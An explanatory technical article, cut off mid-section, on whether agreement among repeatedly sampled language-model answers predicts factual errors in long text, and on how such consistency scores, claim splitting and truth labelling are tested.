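# Whether Agreement Between Sampled Answers Predicts Factual Errors in Long AI-Written Text, and How This Is Tested

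## What consistency confidence is and what it is tested against

Consistency confidence estimates which statements in a language model's answer are likely to be wrong, using only further answers from the same model. A user sends the model a prompt and keeps the reply, called the original response, then sends the same prompt several more times to collect the sampled responses. A statement in the original response gets a high consistency score if most of the sampled responses agree with it, and a low score if few do. To test whether low scores identify errors, researchers compare the scores with a separate judgment of whether each statement is true, which usually requires a source such as an encyclopedia or search engine.

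### Why one prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling routine draws one at random according to those probabilities. The next probabilities depend on the text so far, including the token just drawn, so one unusual draw early on can change much of what follows. If a biography starts by calling its subject Dutch instead of Belgian, the university it names later will probably change too.

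The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature $T$, the routine raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, temperature 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the routine draws the most probable token more often, and at 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. By convention, temperature 0 means that the routine always takes the most probable token. Repeated answers are then nearly identical, which leaves little to compare. Two other settings limit which tokens can be drawn. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose combined probability reaches p.

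In *SelfCheckGPT*, an early version of the method, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) generated the original response at temperature 0 and 20 sampled responses at temperature 1. The response being checked was therefore close to the model's most probable one, and the samples showed how much the model's responses varied from it.

Users of some later models cannot copy this arrangement. An error message posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that a GPT-5 model does not accept a temperature of 0.1, only the default of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, according to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. A user can still send such a model the same prompt ten times, but the original response is then one more random draw, and the user cannot control how much the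 responses vary.

### False claims inside long answers

Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. (In summarization research, the term also covers any claim that the source document does not support, even a true one.) Here the setting is closed-book, meaning that the model answers from what it learned in training, without documents to consult. Its answers are judged against the facts, or in practice against a reference text such as Wikipedia. The sampling routine must choose a token at every step, even when the model's probabilities do not favour a correct one. The model can write that it does not know, but it often writes a plausible name or date instead.

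Current models still make factual errors. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a 59% hallucination rate in November for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The 59% is therefore a share of the responses that were not correct, not of all Astra's responses.

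This rate varies widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so it answered roughly 5 in 100 questions wrongly. The usefulness of consistency confidence depends on whether a model would make the same wrong guess if asked again, which none of these figures measures.

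A long answer can contain many errors. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) asked five models for biographies and for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. An answer contained about 25 claims, which are short statements that can each be judged true or false on their own. One of the five models, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, also graded every model's claims against Wikipedia. It marked 72% of its own biography claims as correct, which works out to about 18 true claims and 7 false ones in an answer of 25. The other four models ranged from 65% to 79%.

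Newer models probably get more claims right, but their longer answers are still more likely to contain an error. If a model were right on 99% of its claims and its errors were independent, about 22% of its 25-claim answers would contain at least one false claim.

A single sentence can also contain both true and false claims. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, 72% of claims passed the check, but only 46% of sentences did. This is expected, since a sentence usually contains several claims and one false claim can make it fail. Manakul and colleagues saw something similar in 1,908 sentences that GPT-3, a much weaker model, wrote for 238 Wikipedia-style passages. Human annotators judged 27% of the sentences accurate, 40% entirely invented, and the remaining 33% on topic but partly wrong. Readers can learn very little from a single verdict on such a passage about which parts to trust, which is why researchers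 are interested in scoring the parts separately.

### When only the text is visible

Another way to look for likely errors is to check each claim against an external database, which works only for facts the database holds. A third is to use the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, on the theory that a low probability on a name or date suggests the model is uncertain. Manakul and colleagues found that GPT-3's token probabilities identified false sentences clearly better than chance.

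Many users and some researchers cannot see those probabilities. Another thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities, and reasoning models write out intermediate working before they answer. A user in the thread did get some logprobs from GPT-5.1, so availability varies by model. Bouchard and colleagues wanted a token-probability baseline for all five of their models but had to leave out Llama-4 because the interface they used to run it did not provide the probabilities.

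One workaround is to use the probabilities of a different model. Manakul and colleagues tried this with LLaMA, an openly available model, in place of GPT-3, and it did noticeably worse than GPT-3's own probabilities. This is perhaps unsurprising, since two models can assign low probability to different statements.

A black-box method avoids the problem by using only the text the model returns. It therefore works with any model that will answer the same prompt repeatedly, including one a user reaches through a chat window. However, it needs extra computation. Ten sampled responses mean ten more long answers, and checking 25 claims against each of them takes 250 comparisons.

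### The two premises

The method rests on two premises:

1. A model that knows a fact repeats it from one answer to the next.
2. A model that is guessing varies its guesses.

Here, a model "knows" a fact if training has left it with a high probability of producing the correct statement when the subject comes up. Manakul and colleagues motivate both premises with a pair of unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text mentions the footballer many times should put most of its probability on "footballer" and very little on "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", which could refer to thousands of people, the probabilities may be nearly flat across professions. Repeated sampling would then give "footballer" again and again for Messi, but a teacher, then a lawyer, then a sailor for John Smith, and usually at most one of these is correct for the John Smith the user had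 in mind.

Using agreement between sampled responses to find errors relies on an empirical claim. Manakul and colleagues write that the responses are "likely" to agree where the model has the knowledge and "likely" to diverge where it does not. Repeated sampling estimates the probability that the model will make a certain claim in reply to a certain prompt, but the mathematics of sampling does not tie that probability to the truth of the claim. A model may have learned a falsehood and state it every time, or it may have learned a truth that it seldom states. How often either happens can differ between models and between subjects, so researchers have to measure it.

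An invented example makes the premises concrete. Suppose that a user asks a model for a short biography of Elsbeth Marrane, who does not exist outside this example, and receives the following original response:

> Elsbeth Marrane was a Belgian botanist who taught at the University of Ghent and published a flora of the Ardennes in 1931. She later directed the botanic garden in Antwerp and died in 1962.

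The response contains six claims. The user sends the prompt five more times and counts how many of the five sampled responses support each claim.

| Claim | Truth label | Sampled responses that support it (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marrane was a botanist. | True | 5 |
| 2. Marrane was Belgian. | True | 5 |
| 3. Marrane taught at the University of Ghent. | True | 4 |
| 4. Marrane published a flora of the Ardennes in 1931. | True | 2 |
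| 5. Marrane directed the botanic garden in Antwerp. | False | 5 |
| 6. Marrane died in 1962. | False | 1 |

Claims 1, 2 and 3 fit the first premise, and claim 6 fits the second. For claim 6, one sample repeats 1962 as the date of death, three give 1955, 1958 and 1967, and one gives no date. The other two claims do not fit the premises. All five samples put Marrane in charge of a garden she never ran, and three of the five leave out a book she did write. Deleting every claim supported by fewer than half of the samples would remove one error and one true claim, and would keep the other error.

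"Support" in the table means entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A sample stating that Marrane "lectured at the University of Ghent for twenty years" entails claim 3, although the wording differs. Claim 3 does not entail the sample, because it does not include the twenty years. A sample that gives 1958 as the year of death contradicts claim 6, and a sample that never mentions the flora is neutral towards claim 4.

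Each answer requires 250 comparisons, so researchers use software to make these judgements. They usually use a natural language inference model, a classifier trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Manakul and colleagues also tried asking a language model whether the sample supported the sentence, yes or no. Either tool can misjudge a pair, so a low score sometimes comes from the tool's mistake rather than from variation in the answers.

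### What a test has to fix in advance

Testing whether consistency predicts truth requires six choices: the task, the unit to score, the consistency score, the number of samples, the source of the truth labels, and the measure that compares scores with labels. Manakul and colleagues and Bouchard and colleagues made quite different choices.

| Choice | Manakul and colleagues | Bouchard and colleagues |
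|---|---|---|
| Task | 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3 | 500 biography prompts and 400 on science and geography, five models |
| Unit | Sentence | Sentence and claim, separately |
| Score | Five kinds, from word-level similarity to asking a language model | Several families, most of them based on entailment or similarity |
| Samples per prompt | 20 | 10 for most scores |
| Truth label | Human annotators, three grades | A language model comparing the text with Wikipedia |
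| Measure | Precision and recall in finding false or true sentences | Mainly how often a true unit outscores a false one, plus calibration |

Most of these choices would change the result for Marrane's biography. Claim 4 scores only two out of five if the score counts supporting samples, but it scores perfectly if only contradictions count, since no sample denies that she wrote the book. The biography's first sentence is entirely true, but if it is scored as a single unit, at most two of the five samples can entail it, because only two mention the flora. The truth label can also be wrong. A grader using a reference article that omits the flora might mark claim 4 false, and the claim's low score would then count as a success for the method.

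## How agreement between sampled answers becomes a score

Comparing two long answers as wholes gives a poor consistency score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Luq*, noted that methods built for short answers give unexpectedly high similarity scores to long answers to the same prompt. Two biographies of the same person share an order of events and much of their vocabulary, even when they disagree on the dates. Most methods for long answers therefore score each sentence or claim separately, and they differ mainly in what they compare it with.

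Below, $s$ is a sentence or claim from the original response, and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the sampled responses.

### Checking a claim against whole answers

The simplest score is the share of sampled responses that entail the claim:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[y_j \Rightarrow s]$$

The arrow stands for "entails", and the bracketed term is 1 if the entailment holds and 0 otherwise. Two of the five samples about Elsbeth Marrane support the claim that she published a flora in 1931, so that claim scores 0.4.

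Manakul and colleagues computed nearly this score from a language model's yes-or-no verdicts. They coded yes as 0, no as 1 and anything else as 0.5, then averaged over the samples. A score of 1 therefore marks a suspicious sentence, the reverse of most other scores. GPT-3 gave a plain yes or no 98% of the time, but weaker models could not do the task.

A natural language inference classifier returns three probabilities instead of a verdict: $p_e$ for entailment, $p_n$ for neutral and $p_c$ for contradiction, which add up to 1. Researchers can average these directly:

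$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \eta(y_j, s)$$

Here $\eta$ is a number that the researcher builds from the three probabilities. Bouchard and colleagues compared three choices:

- entailment, $p_e$
- non-contradiction, $1 - p_c$
- contrasted entailment, $p_e / (p_e + p_c)$, which leaves out the neutral class

SelfCheckGPT's classifier version and LUQ, the method of Zhang and colleagues, both use the contrasted form, which leaves out the neutral class. Manakul and colleagues scored SelfCheckGPT by the contradiction share, $p_c/(p_e+p_c)$. Zhang and colleagues used the entailment share, $p_e/(p_e+p_c)$, because a response can be free of contradictions and still be irrelevant. The two shares add up to 1, so with the same classifier, a sentence's LUQ score is exactly 1 minus its SelfCheckGPT score. Zhang and colleagues' argument is a good reason to prefer $p_e$ to $1-p_c$ when the neutral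 class is kept, but it doesn't separate these two scores. A version called LUQ-Atomic scores claims instead of sentences.

One SelfCheckGPT variant scores each sentence by how improbable it is under a simple statistical language model, without judging entailment. Manakul and colleagues built this model from counts of short word sequences in the samples and the original response. The method takes very little compute, but a true sentence in unusual wording can score as high as a false one, and the score has no upper limit.

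### When a sample leaves the claim out

The three choices of $\eta$ differ most when a sample never mentions the claim. The table uses Marrane's flora as an example, with invented classifier probabilities. Of the five samples, only samples 1 and 2 mention the book.

| Sample | $p_e$ | $p_n$ | $p_c$ | $1-p_c$ | $p_e/(p_e+p_c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
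| 3 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.38** | | | **0.97** | **0.61** |

Under entailment, an omission counts almost as heavily against the claim as a contradiction would. Under non-contradiction it counts as agreement.

Contrasted entailment is meant to ignore neutral verdicts, and Zhang and colleagues argue that neutral sentences generally do not affect how factual a response is. But the formula still includes neutral samples in the average, and each contributes the ratio of two tiny probabilities. Samples 3, 4 and 5 all omit the book, yet they contribute 0.40, 0.60 and 0.10, which are close to noise. Ignoring them would leave only samples 1 and 2 in the average, for a score of 0.98.

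The best treatment depends on what false claims usually look like. Marrane's date of death is false, and three of the five samples give a different year. Suppose the classifier gives those three samples 0.95 for contradiction and 0.01 for entailment, gives the supporting sample the reverse, and treats the sample without a date like sample 3. The date then scores 0.20 on entailment and 0.42 on non-contradiction. This is less than 0.2 below the real book's score on entailment, but more than 0.5 below it on non-contradiction.

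Suppose the original response also credits Marrane with a medal she never won, which no sample mentions. If the classifier treats every sample like sample 3, the medal scores 0.02 on entailment, 0.40 on contrasted entailment and 0.97 on non-contradiction. By non-contradiction, the medal is as trustworthy as the flora. When one answer contains an invented detail, the model's other answers often don't cover the subject, so nothing in them contradicts it.

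This is probably part of why entailment beat the other two choices for every model and dataset that Bouchard and colleagues tried when they compared claims with whole responses. But a model writing five sentences about someone's life has to leave out many things it could have stated correctly. An entailment score therefore partly measures how prominent a fact is, and true but minor claims tend to score low.

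SelfCheckGPT's variants score omissions differently. In the yes-or-no version, a sample that omits a sentence's claim does not support it, so the correct answer is no and the omission counts fully against the sentence. In the classifier version, the omission adds only the noisy ratio.

### Matching a claim to its closest counterpart

Classifiers tend to make more mistakes when the text they compare with a claim is long. One remedy is to split each sample too, compare the unit with every piece, and keep only the best match:

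$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{s' \in y_j} \eta(s', s)$$

Zhang and colleagues call their sentence version LUQ-Pair. Because both texts are now short, $\eta$ can measure similarity instead of entailment. Manakul and colleagues used BERTScore, which pairs up the words of two texts by how similar their numerical representations are. However, similarity is a risky substitute for agreement, because nearly identical sentences can contradict each other on a fact, as "She died in 1962" and "She died in 1958" do.

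The formula also causes two kinds of matching error. One occurs when a sample spreads evidence over several sentences. The first sentence of Marrane's biography covers her nationality, profession, post at Ghent and book. A sample might confirm all of this over three sentences, but none of them would entail the original sentence by itself, so the best match would be poor.

The highest non-contradiction score across a sample's sentences is close to 1 whether the sentence being scored is true or false, because nearly every sample contains an unrelated sentence, which contradicts nothing. This may explain why Bouchard and colleagues' matched non-contradiction score did no better than chance on their science and geography prompts.

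### Asking the model again

The methods so far wait for a sample to mention the claim. Another approach is to ask about it directly.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, explain why a biography cannot be checked by having the model rewrite one sentence several times and seeing whether the meaning changes. One rewrite may describe the person's family and the next the person's profession. This variation comes from the order in which the model presents facts, so it is little help in judging whether the facts are right.

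Their method for long answers has five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into short factual statements, which they call factoids.
2. For each factoid, a language model writes questions to which the factoid could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, without seeing the long answer's wording.
4. Software groups the three answers and the original factoid by meaning. Two statements belong together if each entails the other.
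5. The entropy of the groups, averaged over the questions, is the factoid's uncertainty score.

Entropy measures how evenly the answers spread over the groups. If group $k$ holds a share $p_k$ of the answers, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Four answers that all agree give a score of 0. A three-to-one split gives 0.56, and four different meanings give 1.39. The original version of semantic entropy uses token probabilities to weight each group of answers with the same meaning, but this version counts the answers in each group, so it needs only their text.

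Requiring entailment in both directions can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question from their short-answer tests about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers fell into separate groups and the method wrongly flagged a likely error.

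A less obvious weakness of entropy is that it measures how much the answers vary, regardless of which answer the claim matches. Suppose the original response gives 1962 as the year Marrane died and all three new answers give 1958. The entropy of the four answers is 0.56. It is also 0.56 if two of the new answers give 1962 and only one gives 1958, although the claim then has much more support.

In their generalisation, Bouchard and colleagues generate a first answer to the question and compare later answers with it, using similarity, non-contradiction or exact match. They use the original claim only to produce the question, so the false claim of 1962 would get a perfect score if the model answered 1958 every time.

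#### Why small claims make bad questions

A question-based score also requires a question with one correct answer, and a very small claim may not allow one. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The natural question is what her profession was, but she is a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. A model that knows all this can give a different correct answer each time, which gives the true claim a low score.

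The question "Who worked as an actor?" is worse because thousands of people did, and "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" already contains the answer.

The longer sentence that the claim came from listed all five professions, so it leads to a better question, "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?", whose correct answer is the complete list. Bouchard and colleagues think this helps explain why questions about sentences usually worked better than questions about claims in their tests. They also point out that Farquhar and colleagues, who got better results, used factoids that each contained several of these small claims. Even with the better question, two correct answers can be put in different groups, because an answer that lists four of the five professions does not entail the full list.

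#### Questioning the model about its own story

In *IUQ* (Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification), Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) combine new questions with the simple share of supporting responses. They are concerned that a false statement early in an answer shapes what follows, because the model keeps later statements consistent with earlier ones.

One example is Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Llama-3.3-70B wrote a biography that described him as an Irish architect and invented a firm, a tower and prizes for him. All 11 claims in the biography were false. Three of the five responses described Byrne as an architect, so that claim had a support share of 0.60. When the model was asked for Byrne's profession in a separate session, it answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

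For each claim, IUQ generates up to three questions and several answers to each. The model then estimates, as a percentage, how much the answers contradict the claim and everything before it in the response. Faithfulness, $F$, is 1 minus the average contradiction. For the architect claim, the estimates were 50%, 100% and 100%, which gives $F \approx 0.17$. The 50% was for the answer "He is an architect", which does not contradict the claim, so these estimates are evidently rough.

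Fan and colleagues then carry low faithfulness forward to later claims, with an effect that fades with distance:

$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \bigl(1 - F(c_j)\bigr)\, e^{-\lambda (i-j)}$$

Here $c_i$ is the $i$-th claim in the response, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the effect fades. The published uncertainty score is $U = S \cdot W$, where $S$ is the support share. This formula cannot be quite right, because with $W$ fixed, more support from the samples would mean more uncertainty. The surrounding text describes low faithfulness as a reason to trust $S$ less, which is sensible, but the equation does not compute that. For reproducing the method, the released code is a better guide than the printed formula.

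The example also shows the reverse of the Katherine Ryan problem, because a false claim received the highest faithfulness score of the 11 claims, 0.72. The claim credited Byrne with an invented "President's Award of Excellence in Architecture". When asked what award Byrne had received, the model named two other architecture medals. It rated these answers as only slightly contradictory, since a person can win several awards. Only the claim's support share of 0.20 suggested that it was false. This is the lowest possible value, because the response being checked is one of the five.

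### Placing claims in a graph

With five samples, for example, a claim's support share can take only six values, from 0 to 5 out of 5, so an answer of 25 claims will contain many ties. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, break these ties using information about which claims occur together.

Jiang and colleagues collect the original response and the samples, five or ten in all, and have a language model split five of them into claims. The model merges the lists one at a time, adding a claim only if nothing already on the merged list entails it. Each response and each distinct claim becomes a point in a graph, and a line joins a claim to every response that entails it. The number of lines at a claim, called its degree, is the support count from the first method. They then try other measures of how central a claim is.

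The most successful was closeness, which depends on how many steps separate a claim from every other point. In the form Bouchard and colleagues use, for a graph with $n$ responses and $U$ distinct claims, it is

$$\text{closeness}(s) = \frac{n + 2(U-1)}{\sum_{v \neq s} d(s, v)}$$

where $d(s,v)$ is the number of steps on the shortest path from $s$ to $v$. The top line is the smallest total possible: one step to each response and two to each other claim. A claim that every response supports therefore scores 1.

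Take a small invented graph with three responses, A, B and C, and four claims.

| Claim | Responses that entail it | Support share | Total steps | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marrane was a botanist | A, B, C | 1.00 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Marrane was Belgian | A, B | 0.67 | 13 | 0.69 |
| Marrane had a brother | A | 0.33 | 15 | 0.60 |
| Marrane won a prize | C | 0.33 | 17 | 0.53 |

The claims about the brother and the prize each appear in one response, so their support shares are equal. Closeness also takes into account how much that response has in common with the others, and it ranks the brother claim higher because response A has more in common with them than response C does.

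An agreement score is only useful if false claims tend to appear in responses that have little in common with the rest. Jiang and colleagues checked this by measuring the distances between pairs of claims about people, and found that false claims were generally farther from other claims than true ones were. This pattern should weaken when most samples share the same false story. For example, the claims that Rory Byrne is an architect support one another, so they would be near the centre of a graph.

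Other measures of centrality have less obvious links to truth. Betweenness counts how many shortest paths between other points run through a claim. PageRank estimates how often a random walk along the graph's lines would arrive at the claim. PageRank values add up to 1 across the graph, so with 85 points the average is about 0.01. Such values can rank claims, but they don't measure confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

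### What each method costs

Bouchard and colleagues give formulas for the computation required by all four approaches. The table applies these formulas to roughly the setting they used: $m = 10$ sampled responses, $N_c = 25$ claims and $N_s = 5$ sentences in the original response, and $U = 75$ distinct claims across the samples. The question-based methods use $Q$ questions per unit (one for claims, two for sentences) and $a = 5$ further answers after the first. An additional generation is any language model call beyond the one that produced the original response.

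| Method | Comparisons | Additional generations |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence against whole responses | $mN_s = 50$ | $m = 10$ |
| Claim against whole responses | $mN_c = 250$ | $m + 1 = 11$ |
| Sentence matched to closest sentence | $mN_s^2 = 250$ | $m = 10$ |
| Graph of claims and responses | $mU = 750$ | $3m + 1 = 31$ |
| Questions about sentences | $aQN_s = 50$ | $((1+a)Q+1)N_s = 65$ |
| Questions about claims | $aQN_c = 125$ | $((1+a)Q+1)N_c + 1 = 176$ |

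(For questions about claims, their runtime table lists 250 comparisons, but their formula gives 125 with these settings.)

The table omits claim-to-claim matching because Bouchard and colleagues judged that it would take too much computation. It would require $10 \times 25^2 = 6{,}250$ comparisons per prompt, 25 times as many as matching sentences.

The generations vary in length. A sampled response is a long answer, whereas a reply to a question may be a single name. The comparisons take little compute if a small classifier makes them. On one modest graphics processor, Bouchard and colleagues needed about 2.5 hours per model and dataset to compare claims with whole responses, and 7.5 hours for the graph, not counting text generation.

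When a language model compares the responses, the comparison can take far more computation than generating them. In Fan and colleagues' runs, generating five responses took about 1,300 tokens on average, while deciding which responses supported which claims took about 136,000.

Fan and colleagues report that IUQ uses about 47% more tokens than the graph method. But their count for the graph method includes about 100,000 tokens for labelling the claims true or false, which is needed to test a score but not to compute it. Without those tokens, IUQ's questions, answers and contradiction estimates add about 81% to the graph method's total.

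Methods that use more computation are not reliably more accurate. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, comparing claims with whole responses did about as well as the graph-based method, and much better than asking questions about claims.

### From claim scores to a score for the whole answer

Sometimes a user needs one number for the whole answer, for instance to decide whether to show it. The usual choice is the average of the claim scores. The six claims about Marrane have support shares of 1, 1, 0.8, 0.4, 1 and 0.2, which average 0.73. Four of the six claims are true, a share of 0.67.

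Zhang and colleagues check each response in turn against all the others, then average the results. This average describes how uncertain the model is about the prompt, so it is the same whichever response the user reads. SelfCheckGPT's score applies only to the original response.

Bouchard and colleagues also tried the minimum, the geometric mean and an average weighted by rank. They judged each option by how well an answer's score correlated with the share of its claims or sentences that the grader marked correct. The simple average did best overall, although the geometric mean and the weighted average beat it in roughly a fifth of the combinations of model and method. Using the minimum lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

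A 25-claim answer has a minimum score of 0 whether one claim is unsupported and the other 24 are fully supported, or all 25 are unsupported. Most answers of this length probably contain at least one claim that few samples repeat, even if only because it is a minor detail, so the minimum will be low for good and bad answers alike. The test also favoured averaging because its target was an average.

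The minimum may still be the better choice for a user who wants to catch every answer with even one false claim, as Bouchard and colleagues acknowledge for high-risk uses.

Averaging has its own weakness because it counts every claim equally. A worked example in Bouchard and colleagues' instructions for splitting text takes the fact that the astronaut Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969 and splits it into three claims: one that he was the Command Module Pilot, one that adds the mission, and one that also adds the year. An answer's average can therefore rise or fall depending on how finely the software splits its easy facts.

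## Splitting a long answer into claims and labelling each true or false

Testing a consistency score requires a true or false label for each claim it scores. Researchers split the original response into claims, then have people or software label each one. Both steps introduce errors, so if the score predicts the labels poorly, the result alone does not show how much of the failure is due to the consistency method and how much is due to these errors.

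### Sentences, claims and factoids

Sentences take the least computation to extract. Bouchard and colleagues split text into sentences with spaCy, a text-processing library, without using a large language model. To get claims, they prompted Gemini-2.5-Flash to list independent facts, normally in subject-verb-object form, and to use names instead of pronouns. The biographies Gemini itself wrote averaged 4.4 sentences and 21.8 claims, or about five claims per sentence. Farquhar and colleagues' factoids are between sentences and claims in size, and Bouchard and colleagues did not test units of that size.

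Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) argue in *FActScore* for labelling units smaller than a sentence, because they found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A researcher who labels whole sentences can either count a mixed sentence as false if any part of it is unsupported, or add a grade for partly wrong sentences. Min and colleagues warn that people may disagree about what counts as partly wrong.

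Bouchard and colleagues labelled a sentence false if any claim in it was false, so a sentence with four true claims and one false one got the same label as a sentence that was entirely invented. This is why 72% of the claims in Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies were labelled true, but only 46% of the sentences were.

If each claim had a 72% chance of being true, independently of the others, only about 19% of five-claim sentences would be entirely true. The actual figure is 46%, which suggests that false claims cluster in the same sentences. Even so, a rough calculation from these averages gives about two and a half false claims per sentence that contains any, so around half of the claims in such a sentence are true, and a sentence-level score cannot separate them from the false ones.

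The strict rule also works only if the labeller detects the false part. *CREDENCE* (2026), a study of splitting claims for automated fact-checking, describes a classifier that reads a three-part claim in one pass. If the evidence strongly supports two parts, the classifier may return "support" even though the evidence contradicts the third. The remedy is to label the parts separately and reject the whole claim if any part is refuted. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes the final verdict as a majority vote, which would hide the false part again. The paper's results also suggest that splitting too finely adds noise.

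### How the splitting method changes the result

Researchers often summarize an answer by its factual precision, the share of its claims labelled true. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* that this share depends partly on the method used to split the answer. They took existing biographies of 500 people by each of 12 models, split them with six methods, and labelled the resulting claims with the same procedure. The number of claims that the original sentences supported ranged from 20 to 42 per biography across the splitting methods.

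Their example of splitting errors uses a false sentence calling Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. A splitter that returns only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician" has low coverage, because it leaves out the sentence's errors. A splitter that adds "Charles Babbage was a dancer" has low coherence, because that claim isn't in the sentence and would be wrongly counted as the model's error. A splitter that keeps "philosopher and food critic" together has low atomicity, because one label then covers both a true part and a false part.

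Incoherent claims were most common when Wanner and colleagues split sentences with a grammatical parser. The parser produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash. The original sentences supported only 86% of the parser's claims, compared with about 97% for the best method that prompts a language model. Wanner and colleagues recommend deleting claims that the original sentence doesn't support before labelling the rest. Doing so raised the measured precision in 80 of 84 comparisons, as expected, since Wikipedia is unlikely to support a claim that the splitter made up.

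Even a splitter that makes no mistakes can change the result. The two-sentence biography of Elsbeth Marrane gives a false directorship and a false year of death.

| How the biography is split | Units | True units | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| The six claims used so far | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Claims that add one detail at a time | 11 | 8 | 73% |

The last method splits the statement about the flora into three claims: that Marrane published a flora, that it covered the Ardennes, and that it appeared in 1931. It also adds the claim "Marrane died", which is true even though the year given for the death is wrong. Real splitters work this way too. Wanner and colleagues saw it in the output of FActScore's splitting prompt, and the Michael Collins example in Bouchard and colleagues' prompt shows the same pattern.

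Overlapping claims also complicate tests of consistency scores. "Marrane directed a botanic garden" and "Marrane directed the botanic garden in Antwerp" are both labelled false because of the same error. The sampled responses will probably support both claims or neither, so a test counts one success or failure twice.

A splitter may produce different claims when it is run twice on the same answer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports running VeriScore, a splitting and labelling procedure described below, twice on the same responses. The two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the responses.

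Some of this variation is probably only in wording. *VeriFastScore* (2025) compared claims from a faster substitute for VeriScore with those from the original. Only 23.7% matched when the wording had to be identical, against 71.6% when paraphrases counted. More than a quarter still differed in content or label. Such variation matters less within one study, where researchers can use the same list of claims for both the consistency scores and the truth labels, than when comparing results across studies.

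### Claims that lose their context

A claim that makes sense in its paragraph may be impossible to check by itself. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", taken from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. Without the film's title, a labeller cannot tell whether the claim is true. The missing title also affects the consistency score, because the software comparing the claim with a sampled response cannot identify the film either.

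Estimates of how often splitting produces incomplete facts vary widely. *VeriFact* (2025) counted 70.4% of the facts from FActScore's splitter as incomplete, and 56.7% of those from SAFE, a later procedure that includes a step for restoring context. FActScore's splitter also covered only 60% of the facts listed by human annotators, compared with 77.5% for SAFE.

Bouchard and colleagues found far fewer problems when two of them checked 410 claims by hand. The claims came from 15 responses: three biographies, and three answers from each of their four science and geography categories. The check had three parts:

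- 409 of the 410 claims matched what the response had stated.
- 13 claims, or 3.2%, needed the surrounding text to make sense.
- The splitter had missed 3 claims.

Their prompt required names instead of pronouns, which may explain much of the difference from VeriFact's figures. The two studies may also have applied different standards of completeness. The check is reassuring about lost context and invented claims, but it covered only 15 responses, and the checkers were judging their own system. It did not count overlapping claims or show whether the truth labels were right, because it compared the claims only with the response they came from.

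### Subjective claims

Some claims cannot be judged true or false against a reference text. One worked example in Bouchard and colleagues' splitting prompt includes the claim that Emory University has a strong athletics program, and people could reasonably disagree about what counts as strong. They had a language model classify every claim as objective or subjective, with words such as "important" and "best" as signs of subjectivity, and kept only the objective claims.

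The accuracy figures for biographies may leave out about a quarter of the claims the model wrote, because the filter seems to have removed them. Llama-4 wrote 500 biographies with an average of 21.65 claims each, or about 10,800 in total, but a later analysis of the same biographies used 7,972 objective claims. If the filter accounts for the whole difference, it removed about 26% of the biography claims, compared with only 3% for science and geography.

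Bouchard and colleagues kept every sentence, because most sentences contain several claims and only some may be subjective. This probably widens the gap between sentence accuracy and claim accuracy. If a sentence calls Marrane an important botanist and the reference article doesn't, the sentence can be labelled false even if all its factual claims are true.

### Labels from human annotators

Removing subjective claims still leaves some that are hard to label. Four kinds cause trouble for every procedure:

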